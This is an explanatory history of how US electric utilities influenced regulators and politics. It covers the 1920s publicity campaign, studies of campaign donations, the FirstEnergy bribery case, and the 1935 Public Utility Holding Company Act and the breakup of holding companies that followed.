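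A regulated utility keeps what it saves between price reviews, which helps explain the underspending. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with its $1 million of plant, skips $20,000 of tree-trimming and repairs, which adds a 1% chance each year of a fire that does $1 million of damage. The expected cost is $10,000, so skipping the work is still profitable.

If the fire would do $5 million of damage, the expected cost rises to $50,000, and a company that had to pay in full would do the repairs. But this company has only about $1 million to lose. If it owes more than that, it goes bankrupt, and the victims or the state bear the rest. Liability therefore gives a company a weaker reason to prevent disasters whose damage would exceed its assets.

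Even so, Joseph's experts thought that liability had changed the utilities' behavior much more than fines had. The best example is San Diego Gas and Electric, which caused a devastating fire in 2007. Residents sued, and the company upgraded its fire prevention well beyond what the state required. It also supported new regulation that the other utilities, particularly Pacific Gas and Electric, resisted. Regulators later used its practices as a standard for the others. The two companies had the same form of ownership and state regulator, so ownership cannot explain why one acted years before the other. Together with New York in 1889, this case is better evidence for the effect of outside pressure than of ownership, but all the companies in both cases were private.

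California created a separate safety office, which took over wildfire oversight in 2022 and issues yearly safety certificates. To get one, a utility needs an approved fire plan, an assessment of its safety culture and executive pay that depends partly on safety. A company without a certificate could find it harder to draw on the state's wildfire fund and would probably pay more to borrow. Higher borrowing costs would also raise customers' rates, so the office may be reluctant to deny a certificate. In the first year or two, it approved plans with serious deficiencies on the condition that the companies improve. New York's Mayor Grant had an easier choice when he turned off the arc lights in 1889, because most of the city's streets still had gas lamps.

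## How each kind of owner influenced politics

Mayors, inspectors and state commissions could restrain a utility only as long as voters and politicians backed them. All three kinds of owner therefore tried to win over voters and politicians. Much more is known about the investor-owned companies' efforts because the Senate directed the FTC to examine their files.

### The publicity campaign of the 1920s

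The companies had tried to steer the argument over ownership long before the 1920s. The National Civic Federation presented its 1907 study of private and city plants as objective. McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, conclude from the original documents that utility leaders used their personal networks and control of resources to shape the study. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (1986), Insull also told other executives to promote state regulation by stressing the commissions' power to fix rates, and assured them that regulated rates would still be higher than rates under full competition.

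The National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, ran the national campaign. Its members included more than 500 of the largest private utilities, which accounted for over 90% of the industry's output, according to DeSmog (2023), which summarizes a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The Federal Trade Commission counted 15,820 members in 1926, including equipment makers, engineers and scientists.

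State committees did much of the local work, following a model that Insull's companies set up in Illinois in 1919. The committees read school textbooks and pressed publishers and school officials to change passages that favored city ownership. They also sent speakers to clubs and films to classrooms. Merlin Aylesworth, the association's managing director, advised utility managers to pay local economics professors a retainer of one or two hundred dollars a year.

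Utility companies sent newspapers a stream of free articles, many unsigned. *Courteous Capitalism* (Robert, 2016), a history of utilities' public relations, also describes bribes to editors and the companies' takeover of the Chautauqua circuit, a popular series of traveling lectures. Some critics thought the companies also owned newspapers. Senator George Norris charged that "Power-Trust money" financed Ira Copley's 23 newspapers in Illinois and California. Time's *Power & the Press, cont* reported that Copley went to Washington to give the FTC a statement.

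### Who paid for it

Gruening's *The public pays* (1931) condensed three years of the FTC's evidence for general readers. Its title echoes Aylesworth, who had told managers not to worry about the expense because the public paid it.

Companies could include dues and publicity in their operating costs, which customers repaid in full under the commissions' formula. Suppose the made-up utility from the earlier sections, which sells 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, spends $2,000 on dues, pamphlets and speakers. If the commission allows the expense, the price rises by 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a year pays 12 cents for the campaign. Few people would notice the 12 cents, but it helps pay for a campaign against the city plant in the earlier comparison, which would save that household $3.60 a year. If the commission refuses the expense, the shareholders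 pay it.

Small customers probably paid most of the cost. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 1928 that lighting customers used 25% to 30% of the power but provided 60% to 70% of the revenue, so they paid roughly five times as much per kilowatt-hour as everyone else. Factories got low rates because they could generate their own power. Households could not, so they depended on regulators and their own votes, which the companies wanted to win.

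The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of the industry, argues in *Power Trip Getting Lobbying Ads Out Of Utility Bills* (2025) that utilities still charge customers for lobbying and image advertising.

### Customers as shareholders

Companies also had their employees sell stock to customers. By the crash of 1929, according to Robert, employees of electric, telephone and streetcar companies had sold stock directly to a fifth of all Americans who owned shares. The sales raised capital, and executives hoped that customers who collected dividends would vote against city ownership.

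A $100 share paying 7% brought in $7 a year, almost twice the $3.60 that the household in the example would save under a city plant. The comparison exaggerates the conflict, since a city that bought the company would give the shareholder some money back. But shareholders had reason to fear that the city would pay too little. Much of the stock was nonvoting preferred, so the companies gained allies without giving up any control.

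### What the inquiry found, and whether the campaign worked

The industry tried to stop the Senate's inquiry. In 1928 the utility associations' joint committee paid Irvine Lenroot, a former senator from Wisconsin, $20,000 to help oppose it. The Senate gave the work to the FTC, as the companies had preferred, instead of to a committee of its own.

The FTC drew mostly on the companies' own records, and company lawyers could object, cross-examine witnesses and offer evidence, so its account of what the companies did is hard to dismiss. In its 1928 annual report, the FTC said the association had sometimes been "lacking in frankness toward the public." It later published a separate volume on the electric and gas associations' publicity and propaganda. After Insull's companies failed, Time wrote that the public, Congress and the FTC saw the power business as the "prime bad boy" of American industry.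 In 1933 the companies replaced the association with a new one, the Edison Electric Institute.

It is much harder to say whether the campaign changed many votes. Many cities gave up their utilities at its height, but the high costs of small plants could explain much of that. Robert finds that the executives themselves never thought publicity or stock sales could replace polite service. One blamed rude clerks for Southern California Edison losing its Los Angeles business to the city in 1917.

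### Insull and the 1926 Senate race

Insull also spent money directly on elections. In 1926 he gave $125,000 to Frank Smith, a Republican running for the US Senate from Illinois. Smith was chairman of the Illinois Commerce Commission, which set the rates of Insull's companies. A Senate committee exposed the gift that summer. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

Insull said he opposed Smith's rival, Senator William McKinley, for voting to join the World Court. That may be true, and McKinley had made a fortune in utilities himself. But a company with $100 million of plant gains $100,000 a year from every tenth of a percentage point that a commission adds to its rate of return. Smith, who headed the commission, owed Insull a great deal even if Insull asked for nothing.

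### Jobs and budgets in city systems

A city that owned its utility had less need to buy influence over a regulator, because in most states it set its own rates. The danger was patronage, which Troesken described, with politicians using the plant's jobs to stay in office. If a mayor adds ten unneeded workers at $1,000 a year to the hypothetical city plant, each of its 20,000 customers pays 50 cents a year. Few customers will go to a meeting over 50 cents, but ten families have a strong reason to vote for the mayor. This is Stigler's argument about capture, with city workers in place of shareholders. The efficiency of the city plants that Hausman and Neufeld studied suggests that overstaffing was not severe everywhere, at least in small plants.

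The utility's income was another temptation for city councils. Seattle's city plant took in about $5 million a year from nearly 100,000 customers, according to a 1936 speech published by the SEC. Each year it repaid about $1.5 million of its bonds and paid $1.33 million in interest. It also paid about $500,000, or about $5 per customer, in state and city taxes and "donations" to the city's general fund. That was a tenth of the average bill. A council that wanted more money could take it through electric rates, which may be easier than raising property taxes in an election year.

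Seattle's voters also protected the city's electric utility from a politician. In 1931 Mayor Frank Edwards fired J. D. Ross, who had run it for twenty years. Voters recalled the mayor four months later, and Ross got his job back. Shareholders scattered across the country could hardly have organized so quickly. But the recall also gave later mayors reason to hesitate before overruling Ross, whether or not he was right.

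City utilities formed a national lobby of their own, the American Public Power Association, in 1940. Its dues also came out of customers' bills.

### Cooperatives in Washington

Cooperatives needed Congress more than they needed state politicians, because the federal government lent them money and often supplied their power. Their national association, NRECA, began in 1942 and soon hired Clyde Ellis, a former congressman from Arkansas, to run it. In 1944 Congress cut the interest rate on REA loans from 3% to 2% and extended the term from 25 years to 35. On the typical early loan of $230,000, this lowered annual payments from about $13,200 to about $9,200.

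In the 1940s the rate was close to the government's cost of borrowing, so the subsidy was small. The rate stayed at 2% until the end of 1972, when the Treasury was paying around 6%. At that point a 35-year loan of $230,000 cost taxpayers about $97,000 in present value, or 42% of the loan. Nearly every farm had power by then. The Nixon administration stopped the 2% loans, and in 1973 Congress set the rate for most new loans at 5%.

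Federal law also gave cooperatives and public bodies first claim on power from many federal dams, and they lobbied to keep that priority. Customers of private companies helped pay for those dams through their taxes but had lower priority for the cheap power.

Cooperatives answered the private companies' publicity with their own. In the 1940s a statewide newspaper in Wisconsin defended them against the claim that subsidized power would undo American democracy, and cooperatives elsewhere started similar newspapers. Members paid for this lobbying and publicity, just as the private companies' customers paid for theirs. But members could vote out a board that wasted their money, at least if enough of them turned up, while taxpayers had no vote in the cooperative.

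### What campaign money buys

Insull's gift and Seattle's recall are single cases, so they are weak evidence of how much political spending changes rates in general. Comparing utilities that give a lot with utilities that give little does not answer the question either, since a company may give more because its regulator is already friendly or because its regulator is hostile.

Van Orden (2023), in *Power Play*, used a better comparison, the repeal of the 1935 Act. The Act had barred the holding companies registered under it, and their subsidiaries, from giving company money to political campaigns, even in states that let other corporations give. Congress repealed it in 2005. From 2006 these utilities could give company money to candidates or parties in 30 states, but state law still prohibited this in the other 20. Congress probably did not intend this difference between states, since the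 official analyses of the repeal dealt mostly with mergers and overlooked its effect on donations. Before and after the repeal, companies in all 50 states could run political action committees, which pass on donations from employees and shareholders.

Van Orden studied the return on equity, the profit rate that a commission allows on the part of the rate base that shareholders paid for. The rate of return in the commissions' formula blends this with the interest on debt. Contracts set the interest, but commissions must use their judgment to set the return on equity. In one California case, Pacific Gas and Electric asked for 12%, the state's consumer advocate proposed 8.49%, and the commission allowed 10.25%.

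The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how returns changed in the two groups of states:

**effect = change in the 30 states − change in the 20 states**

For example, suppose the allowed return falls with interest rates, from 10.8% to 9.9% in the 20 states and from 10.8% to 10.3% in the 30 where companies can give. The 20 states show roughly what would have happened in the 30 without the new donations, so the donations are estimated to have raised returns by 0.4 points.

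Using 246 rate decisions from 2000 to 2015, Van Orden estimates an effect of about 0.4 percentage points on the allowed return on equity. Utilities in the 30 states had an average rate base of about $1.76 billion before the repeal. If shareholders financed half of that, the effect would be worth about $3.5 million a year. Each holding company's yearly donations in a state rose by about $46,000 more in the 30 states than in the other 20. Before the repeal, they averaged about $51,000 in the 30 states.

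| States that allowed company donations | Extra donations a year | Extra allowed return, basic estimate | With political and economic controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | $46,000 | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| 16 with no limit on gifts to candidates or parties | $64,000 | 0.39 points | 0.45 points |
| 14 with limits on both | $16,000 | 0.45 points | 0.36 points |

The estimates in the table also allow for lasting differences between holding companies. Limits clearly held down donations, but it is much less clear that they held down returns. The estimates for the 14 states with limits are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or from the estimates for the 16 states without them. In the basic version, the effect is larger in the states with limits. If donations were what influenced the commissions, a quarter of the money should probably have led to a smaller increase.

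Other results fit the idea that the donations had an effect. Donations to candidates rose more in years when a commission set new rates, and the increase went to candidates who won. Returns rose by about 0.5 points where the legislature had to approve commissioners, but did not rise where it had no say. They also rose more under Democratic governors than Republican ones. Van Orden attributes this difference to Republicans already favoring the utilities, which left donations less to change.

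### What else could explain the result

The repeal also set off a wave of mergers, and a commission might allow a higher return to a company with a riskier new owner. To check whether this explained the effect, Van Orden compared companies with the same parent, and the effect barely changed. Companies in the 30 states were also not significantly more likely to change owners or seek new rates.

Van Orden also looked at holding companies that the Act had exempted, which could already give money in the 30 states. Their allowed returns did not systematically rise after the repeal, which supports his account. But their donations did rise, even though the law had not changed for them. They may have been keeping up with rivals, as he suggests, or political changes in those states may have been raising everyone's donations regardless of the repeal.

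The data do not separate company money from money that came through political action committees. They also leave out independent election spending, which the Supreme Court opened to corporations in every state in 2010. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for the simplest estimate runs from just below zero to about 0.9 points, although adding controls makes the estimate more certain. Van Orden notes that a study of insurance companies found no benefit from looser donation laws, and that another study of utilities found no link between state donation laws and allowed returns.

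Taken literally, the figures imply that $46,000 in donations bought $4 million, about 87 times as much. That is hard to believe, because companies would surely have given far more if donations paid so well. *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence* (Van Orden, 2022), a draft, estimated a similar effect on returns, 0.45 points, but put the payoff from political spending at just over 800%, about a tenth of what the later figures imply. The estimated effect on returns is more trustworthy than the estimated payoff. The donations may be only the visible part of a relationship that also includes lobbying, jobs and money given through other groups.

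### FirstEnergy in Ohio

Ohio law barred corporations from giving money directly to candidates, so FirstEnergy, an investor-owned holding company in Akron, sent about $60 million through nonprofits that did not have to name their donors. The money helped Larry Householder elect allies and become speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 he pushed through House Bill 6, which made customers pay to rescue two nuclear plants linked to the company. The nonprofits then paid for a dirty-tricks campaign to stop voters from repealing the law.

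ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) puts the rescue at $1 billion, while Law360's *Ex-FirstEnergy Execs Face New Bribery Charges After Mistrial* puts it at $1.3 billion. At the lower figure, the law promised about $17 for every dollar spent on the $60 million scheme. It also guaranteed the profits of FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Getting Politics Out of Utility Bills* (2023).

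FirstEnergy also wanted influence over its regulator. In 2019 it paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before Governor Mike DeWine appointed him chairman of the state commission. Prosecutors say Randazzo then helped draft and advance House Bill 6. Van Orden notes that the company wanted to delay a review of its rates to keep them high.

FirstEnergy fired its chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, in October 2020, after federal agents arrested Householder. The company agreed in 2021 to pay a $230 million penalty, and legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy that year. Householder is serving a 20-year sentence. Randazzo died while facing state and federal charges.

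Jones and Dowling went on trial in a state court in Akron in early 2026. After six weeks of evidence and nine days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in March. In June a grand jury indicted them again, on a combined 22 counts that include bribery and conspiracy, while their lawyers were still asking the judge to acquit them on the first set. One disputed question at the trial was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the company paid him, since he had not yet taken office. Jon Husted, Ohio's lieutenant governor at the time and now a US senator, testified that Jones and Dowling were still pushing for someone else to get the job.

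Other investor-owned utilities have used similar methods. In Florida, the Orlando Sentinel reported that consultants paid by Florida Power and Light ran a scheme to put "ghost candidates" on the ballot and draw votes from legislators who had challenged the company. In Illinois, ComEd, the successor to Insull's Chicago company, arranged jobs and contracts for associates of the House speaker, Michael Madigan, whom a jury convicted of corruption in 2025.

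Two of the Ohio nonprofits that FirstEnergy secretly funded in 2018 gave $2 million in 2026 to super PACs backing Husted's Senate campaign (Anderson 2026, *Pro-Husted Super PACs received $2 million this year from 501(c)(4) groups*). Super PACs can raise unlimited money for their own election advertising. The nonprofits can keep their donors secret, so Ohio voters had no easy way to find out whether the 2026 money came from FirstEnergy or someone else.

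## What the 1935 Act required and how it survived

The main purpose of the 1935 Act was to flatten the utility pyramids and break up groups whose properties were scattered across the country. According to the SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC*, the federal government had never before had the power to reshape an entire industry in peacetime. The ban on company donations, which Congress lifted in 2005, was a small part of the Act.

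### Why Congress wanted more than regulation

In January 1935 Roosevelt met his advisers to decide whether to regulate the structure of holding companies or tax dividends paid from one company to another, according to John Riggs's account in HistoryNet. A tax would have hit the holding companies with the most layers hardest. If the government took 10% of each payment, $100 of dividends moving up three levels would shrink to $72.90. Roosevelt chose to regulate the companies' structure. Some members of Congress wanted the government to take over the utilities, but he wanted most of them to stay private.

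Ordinary regulation could have dealt with many of the abuses. A federal agency could have examined a parent company's books, which state commissions could not do, and forbidden excessive service fees. It could also have protected future investors, which mattered after the crash. According to the SEC Historical Society, 53 holding companies went bankrupt and 23 others, with more than half a billion dollars of securities, defaulted on their interest.

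But rules about future fees, loans and securities would have left the existing pyramids in place. In the earlier examples, a ban on overcharging would have cut customers' bills by $15,000 a year, but someone could still have controlled $100 million of utility assets with $195,000.

The Senate committee behind the bill gave two reasons for going further, which the Supreme Court later quoted in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946) and *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946). The committee thought breaking up the groups would make regulation work, since a state commission had a better chance of supervising a company that operated in one region. It also thought the groups had become "too big to permit the functioning of democratic institutions." A holding company that obeyed every rule on fees would still have had the money and reach to run a publicity campaign like the one in the 1920s. Ritchie's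 *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* compares this approach to the views of Justice Louis Brandeis, who distrusted large businesses.

Joseph Kennedy, the first chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned Roosevelt that giving the agency the job would expose it to pressures it might not be able to withstand, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*.

### Willkie's case against breakup

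Wendell Willkie, the president of Commonwealth and Southern, became the industry's best-known spokesman. He told a House committee that a few bad actors had caused the abuses. He supported every provision of the bill except the one that would abolish holding companies, and he later claimed credit for naming that provision the "death sentence." Some of his colleagues thought he had conceded too much.

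Willkie had already offered Roosevelt an alternative at a White House meeting in January. He said that if Congress passed a federal incorporation law, the industry could get rid of holding companies by itself. Presumably he meant that one company with a federal charter could own utilities in many states directly. Roosevelt liked the idea but told Willkie it was futile to try to stop the breakup. Willkie's proposal would have removed the layers in a pyramid, but a single national company would have been as large and powerful as the group it replaced.

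The companies also warned that investors would suffer. North American, one of the largest groups, later argued in court that breakup would cause "a vast destruction of values." It said its stockholders had pooled their money to benefit from common management of varied properties, and that the law would take that benefit away. It also denied committing any of the abuses that Congress listed.

The industry's best example was North American, which served more than 3 million electric customers. The SEC itself found that the company left operations to local managers and sold its subsidiaries no supplies or engineering services. It did dominate their financing. A law aimed only at proven abuses might have left the company mostly intact. The Supreme Court answered that Congress meant to remove potential sources of harm rather than punish past offenders, and could act before the harm occurred.

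### What the Act required

Title I of the U.S. *Public Utility Act of 1935* contains the holding company rules. Any company that controlled at least 10% of the votes in a utility, or in another holding company, counted as a holding company unless it persuaded the SEC that it had no real control. The SEC could also find that someone with a smaller stake had a "controlling influence." The low threshold covered groups that controlled companies with a minority of the votes, which a 50% threshold would have missed. Electric Bond and Share, for example, controlled American Power and Light with 20.7% of the votes, and through it controlled 21 more companies.

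Congress exempted governments from the Act, so the rules did not cover city utilities. It also told the SEC to exempt holding company groups that did nearly all their business in one state, unless the exemption would hurt the public. State commissions had the best chance of supervising those groups.

Other holding companies had to register. An unregistered one could not sell power across state lines, or use the mail to sell securities or carry out service contracts. To register, a company had to disclose its charter, major contracts, directors' pay and up to five years of accounts.

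A registered company needed the SEC's approval to issue new securities, which generally had to be common stock with full voting rights or bonds with a first claim on property. The SEC could refuse any security that did not suit the company's earning power. Companies could still replace old issues, but building a new pyramid out of nonvoting stock became much harder. Congress also barred registered companies from selling their securities door to door or through their utilities' employees.

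Buying a utility also required SEC approval. The price had to bear a fair relation to what investors had put into the plant or to what it could earn. The Insull company that paid about three times book value for the Gary utility would have had trouble meeting that test. The purchase also had to help develop an economical, connected system.

The Act also barred holding companies from borrowing from their utilities, except to renew old loans. With rare exceptions, a holding company could not sell services to its utilities itself, and its service subsidiaries had to charge them at cost. The companies could no longer contribute to political parties or to candidates for federal, state or local office, and their lobbyists had to report their pay and expenses monthly.

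Section 11, the "death sentence" clause, had two parts. The first limited each group to one "integrated" system, meaning power plants and lines that were or could be connected and that a company could run economically as a unit. The system had to stay within one region and be small enough not to impair local management or regulation. A group could keep another system only if the SEC found that the additional system would lose substantial economies on its own, that it was in the same state or an adjoining one, and that the combination would not be too large.

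The second part required the SEC to act against any company that needlessly complicated the group's structure or gave some investors an unfair share of the votes. It also allowed at most two holding companies above an operating company. If company A controlled B, B controlled C, and C controlled an operating company, Section 11 required A to give up control of B, because B's subsidiary C was itself a holding company. A chain like Hopson's, with twelve companies, was therefore illegal regardless of how well he ran it.

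### The fight in Congress

Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana and Representative Sam Rayburn of Texas introduced the bill in February 1935. Wheeler's version was harsher than the final Act and would have ended every holding company within five years unless the Federal Power Commission certified that the company was needed. The roll calls below come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

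| Date (1935) | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Senate | Strike the death sentence clause | 44 | 45 |
| June 11 | Senate | Require a finding of guilt before breaking up a company | 43 | 45 |
| June 11 | Senate | Pass the bill | 56 | 32 |
| July 2 | House | Replace the Senate's text with a milder version | 258 | 147 |
| July 2 | House | Remove Section 11 altogether | 93 | 312 |
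| July 2 | House | Pass the milder version | 323 | 81 |
| August 1 | House | Accept the Senate's Section 11 | 155 | 209 |
| August 22 | House | Accept a compromise Section 11 | 219 | 142 |
| August 24 | House | Approve the final bill | 222 | 112 |

Senator William Dieterich of Illinois, who proposed striking the clause, told the Senate that Roosevelt supported him. But Wheeler had gone to the White House that day, and Roosevelt had given him a handwritten note opposing the amendment. Wheeler read it aloud, and the amendment lost by one vote, although 28 Democrats voted for it. A second amendment to the bill, close to Willkie's position, would have let the government break up only companies it had proved guilty of wrongdoing. It failed by two votes.

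The House leadership's rules made it easier for Democrats to vote against Roosevelt. The chairman of the Rules Committee allowed only a teller vote on restoring the clause, so members were counted but their names were not recorded. The House rejected the clause on July 1. The next day it replaced the Senate's text in a recorded vote, and on August 1 it again refused to accept the Senate's Section 11. But the House did not side entirely with the companies, since it also refused by a wide margin to drop Section 11.

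### The telegrams

Members of Congress received thousands of telegrams against the clause. Representative Dennis Driscoll of Pennsylvania got more than 800 from the small town of Warren. Nearly three-quarters of the names on them came from early in the alphabet, as if someone had worked through a phone book, and many of the people named denied sending anything.

On July 12, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama opened hearings on the lobbying. His staff found that a salesman at the Warren office of Associated Gas and Electric, Hopson's group, had produced the telegrams, and that the company paid messengers three cents per signature. Nationally, Black's committee traced more than 14,000 telegrams to eleven locations. Ritchie reports that utility lobbyists had paid for practically all of them, and Pérez-González notes that companies could recover the campaign's cost from customers through their rates.

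Black's first witness ran a lobbying group called the Committee of Public Utility Executives. He admitted that the Edison Electric Institute, the industry's new trade body, had set up the group and told him to take no minutes and to hide the connection. Hopson avoided Black's subpoenas until the Senate issued a warrant for his arrest. His testimony and a tax return that Roosevelt released showed that he had diverted money owed to shareholders and that his company had destroyed records.

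The hearings on the scandal probably won the bill some support in the House, but not a majority, so it is unclear whether the scandal saved it. On July 2, 36% of the House members who voted opposed replacing the Senate's text. On August 1, after nearly three weeks of hearings, 43% voted to accept the Senate's Section 11, though fewer members voted and the question was slightly different. Roosevelt also had an ally hold back a popular tax bill, so that Congress could not leave for the summer until the two chambers agreed.

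### How the final clause differed

Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who advised Roosevelt, worked out a compromise with Senator Alben Barkley of Kentucky. It dropped the five-year deadline and the need for a certificate. A holding company could survive if it kept to one connected system and a simple structure, and it might also keep nearby systems that could not operate on their own. The Senate's bill had also required the SEC to reorganize or dissolve a company that broke the rules on structure, but the final Act let the SEC order whatever steps it found necessary.

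Ritchie describes this as shifting the burden of proof from the companies to the SEC. The burden did shift on whether a holding company could exist, because the SEC now had to hold a hearing and issue an order before breaking one up. But a company that wanted to keep a second system still needed the SEC to find that it met all three conditions.

The compromise helped the biggest groups less than the change in wording suggests. Willkie's company owned utilities in several regions, so it still faced breakup. The SEC also kept the power to dissolve a company, as the Supreme Court later confirmed. Roosevelt signed the bill on August 26.

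### Refusing to register

Seventeen days after Congress passed the Act, utility executives announced that they would challenge it in court. Fifty-seven smaller utilities registered, but more than a hundred companies sued in thirteen federal courts. Willkie refused to register Commonwealth and Southern.

The first important ruling came from a Baltimore case that was hardly a real contest. A bankrupt holding company asked the court to decide whether the Act was constitutional. A bondholder who opposed the Act hired John W. Davis, a leading Wall Street lawyer. A creditor defended it, but his lawyer worked for utilities and was known for opposing the Act. The SEC was not a party and could only offer arguments as a "friend of the court." In November 1935 the judge declared the whole Act unconstitutional. James Landis, Kennedy's successor at the SEC, called the proceedings a sham.

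The SEC wanted to choose its own test case. It sued Electric Bond and Share only for failing to register, because registration was much easier to defend than Section 11. It also tried to delay the case because it expected at least one conservative justice to retire. Meanwhile, it agreed not to enforce the rest of the Act, according to Time's *6-to-1*.

Two conservative justices had retired by the time the Supreme Court decided *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. SEC* in March 1938. Roosevelt had replaced them with Hugo Black and Stanley Reed, but Reed took no part because he had worked on the case for the government. The Court ruled 6 to 1 that holding companies had to register. It refused the companies' request to rule on the rest of the Act because the SEC had sued only over registration. Willkie announced within hours that Commonwealth and Southern would register.

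### From voluntary plans to orders

After the ruling, the SEC asked the companies to propose their own ways of complying with Section 11. According to an SEC speech from July 1938, the companies barely opposed simplifying complex structures and mainly attacked the one-system rule. This is unsurprising, because a company could remove the middle layers of a pyramid and still control every utility at the bottom, while the one-system rule would take utilities away from it.

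Burns (1938), in *Simplification of Holding Company Systems*, told the American Bar Association that the law went well beyond removing layers of holding companies. It was meant to reorganize the country's utilities into separate connected systems, with few exceptions. In most of their plans, the companies tried to keep their scattered holdings, so in 1940 the SEC began formal proceedings against the largest groups. When some companies asked for a delay in 1941 because of wartime demand, SEC chairman Edward Eicher refused, arguing that scattered ownership had "Balkanized" the country's utilities and made it harder to plan for the power each region needed.

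North American was among the first to receive a far-reaching order. Its group had about 80 companies in seventeen states and the District of Columbia, with more than $2.3 billion of capital. In 1942 the SEC told it to give up nearly everything except its system around St. Louis. North American argued that the SEC had no right to choose which system the company kept, and that the one-system rule was unconstitutional.

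The Supreme Court upheld the rule in April 1946. North American argued that owning shares was not interstate commerce, so Congress could not regulate it. The justices answered that a holding company's interstate business depended on those shares, which let it control distant utilities. They also rejected the claim that the order took property without compensation, since Section 11 required any plan to be fair and did not force the company to dump its shares for cash.

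In November the Court upheld the rule against needless layers. The case concerned American Power and Light and Electric Power and Light, two companies that stood between Electric Bond and Share and its utilities. Until 1935 neither had offices or employees of its own. Shortly before the Act took effect, Electric Bond and Share gave each company officers and a suite in its own building but kept control. Through a stake in American Power and Light with a book value of nearly $10 million, it controlled companies with $729 million of capital, a ratio of 1 to 73. The SEC had ordered both companies dissolved, and the Court agreed that the SEC had the power to do so.

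The two companies had filed plans that would have let them survive, but only after more than a year of hearings. The SEC rejected the plans without a hearing because they were plainly inadequate. Justice Wiley Rutledge accepted the outcome but thought the law entitled the companies to a hearing on their plans. Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the Court, reasoned that such a right would let companies file weak plans just to gain time.

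### How the groups gave up their utilities

A holding company could break up its group by giving a utility's shares to its own stockholders instead of selling them. Suppose it has 1 million shares of stock and owns all 500,000 shares of a utility in a distant state. It can give its stockholders one utility share for every two shares they hold. Someone with 100 shares keeps them, receives 50 shares of the utility, and can vote directly in both companies. The holding company's stock should fall by roughly the utility's value, so the stockholder loses little. North American gradually distributed its Detroit Edison stock this way before it lost in the Supreme Court.

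A holding company could also sell a utility's shares to the public or to another company and use the money to pay off its own bonds and preferred stock. The Senate committee expected this to prevent the collapse in prices that the industry feared, because each block of utility securities sold would let a company retire a block of its own.

Deciding who should get the shares was harder. American Power and Light and its sister company owed their preferred stockholders years of missed dividends, so the preferred stockholders might claim any utility share that went to the common stockholders. The SEC had to find that a plan was fair to everyone affected. If a court had to enforce the plan, it also reviewed the plan's fairness.

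Typically, according to Pérez-González, the top holding company disappeared and its largest connected system became a separate company. The group distributed its distant utilities to stockholders or sold them to outside buyers, and it sold or closed many of its smaller businesses.

### Why it took so long

The SEC reported nearly complete compliance by about 1952, some seventeen years after Roosevelt signed the Act.

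| Period | Main cause of delay | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| August 1935 to March 1938 | Refusal to register | 2½ years |
| March 1938 to early 1940 | Voluntary plans | 2 years |
| Early 1940 to November 1946 | Hearings, orders and appeals | 6½ years |
| November 1946 to about 1952 | Carrying out the plans | 5 to 6 years |

The refusal to register delayed the breakup less than the table suggests, because Congress had told the SEC not to issue orders under Section 11 until January 1938. It mainly delayed the rules on fees, loans and new securities, which could have protected customers and investors from 1936. Appeals delayed the breakup more. The SEC ordered American Power and Light dissolved in 1942, and the company was still fighting the order four years later.

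Some of the delay came from protections for the companies and their investors. A company had a year to obey an order, and the SEC could extend that by another year. Each plan needed a hearing, and many plans had to divide assets among several kinds of investor. A faster process would have given stockholders less chance to object to an unfair division. But holding company managers had little reason to hurry, since they stayed in control during the proceedings.

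Between 1938 and 1950, holding companies gave up 759 subsidiaries. In 1958 only 18 registered interstate holding companies remained.

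## What the breakup and the 2005 repeal changed

The holding companies had warned that the breakup would destroy the value of their utilities, while supporters of the breakup had said it would make utilities easier to regulate. Pérez-González studied how the freed utilities performed, using reports that operating companies filed with the Federal Power Commission. The 2015 working paper version of his study has 2,754 yearly records from 1937 to 1960 for 291 operating companies, which held 94% of the industry's assets.

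In 1935, 250 of the 291 companies belonged to a holding company. Pérez-González could identify the 1955 owners of 213 of the 291. Of these, 126 (59%) were standalone companies, and 93 of the 126 had left a group since 1935. The share of companies with at least three layers of owners above them fell from more than a third in 1935 to zero in 1955.

### Distance from the parent

In 1937 and 1939, before the SEC began its proceedings against the big holding company groups, utilities in a group produced about 25% more power from the same inputs than independent ones and charged about 23% less. Utilities with four or more layers of companies above them had little of this advantage. These differences don't establish what holding companies did for their utilities, because they may have bought ones that were already well run. Following the same utilities over time would not isolate the holding companies'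 effect either, since the postwar boom helped nearly all utilities.

The one-system rule worked almost like an experiment, because a utility far from its parent was likely to become independent whether its managers were good or bad. For each group, Pérez-González calculated the share of utilities that were at least 500 miles from the top company. In the least scattered third of his sample by that measure, about 27% of the utilities were independent by 1955, compared with nearly 80% in the most scattered third.

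He then checked whether utilities from scattered groups improved more between 1937–39 and 1955–60 than utilities from compact ones. With one measure of distance, the method comes down to a division:

**effect of independence = extra improvement in scattered groups ÷ extra chance of independence in scattered groups**

Utilities lose some power between the plant and the customer. A utility whose whole group was distant from the parent was 63 percentage points more likely to become independent than one whose group was all nearby, and its losses fell by 1.4 points more. If distance lowered losses only by making independence more likely, independence lowered them by 1.4 ÷ 0.63, or about 2.2 points.

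| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of independence | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from the same inputs | n/a | +31% | Barely |
| Power lost | 10.7% of supply | −2.2 points | Yes |
| Generating costs | 29.5% of sales | −13 points | Yes |
| Administrative costs | 6.9% of sales | −0.5 points | No |
| Operating profit | 9.3% of assets | +4.4 points | Yes |
| Average price | n/a | −7.5% | No |

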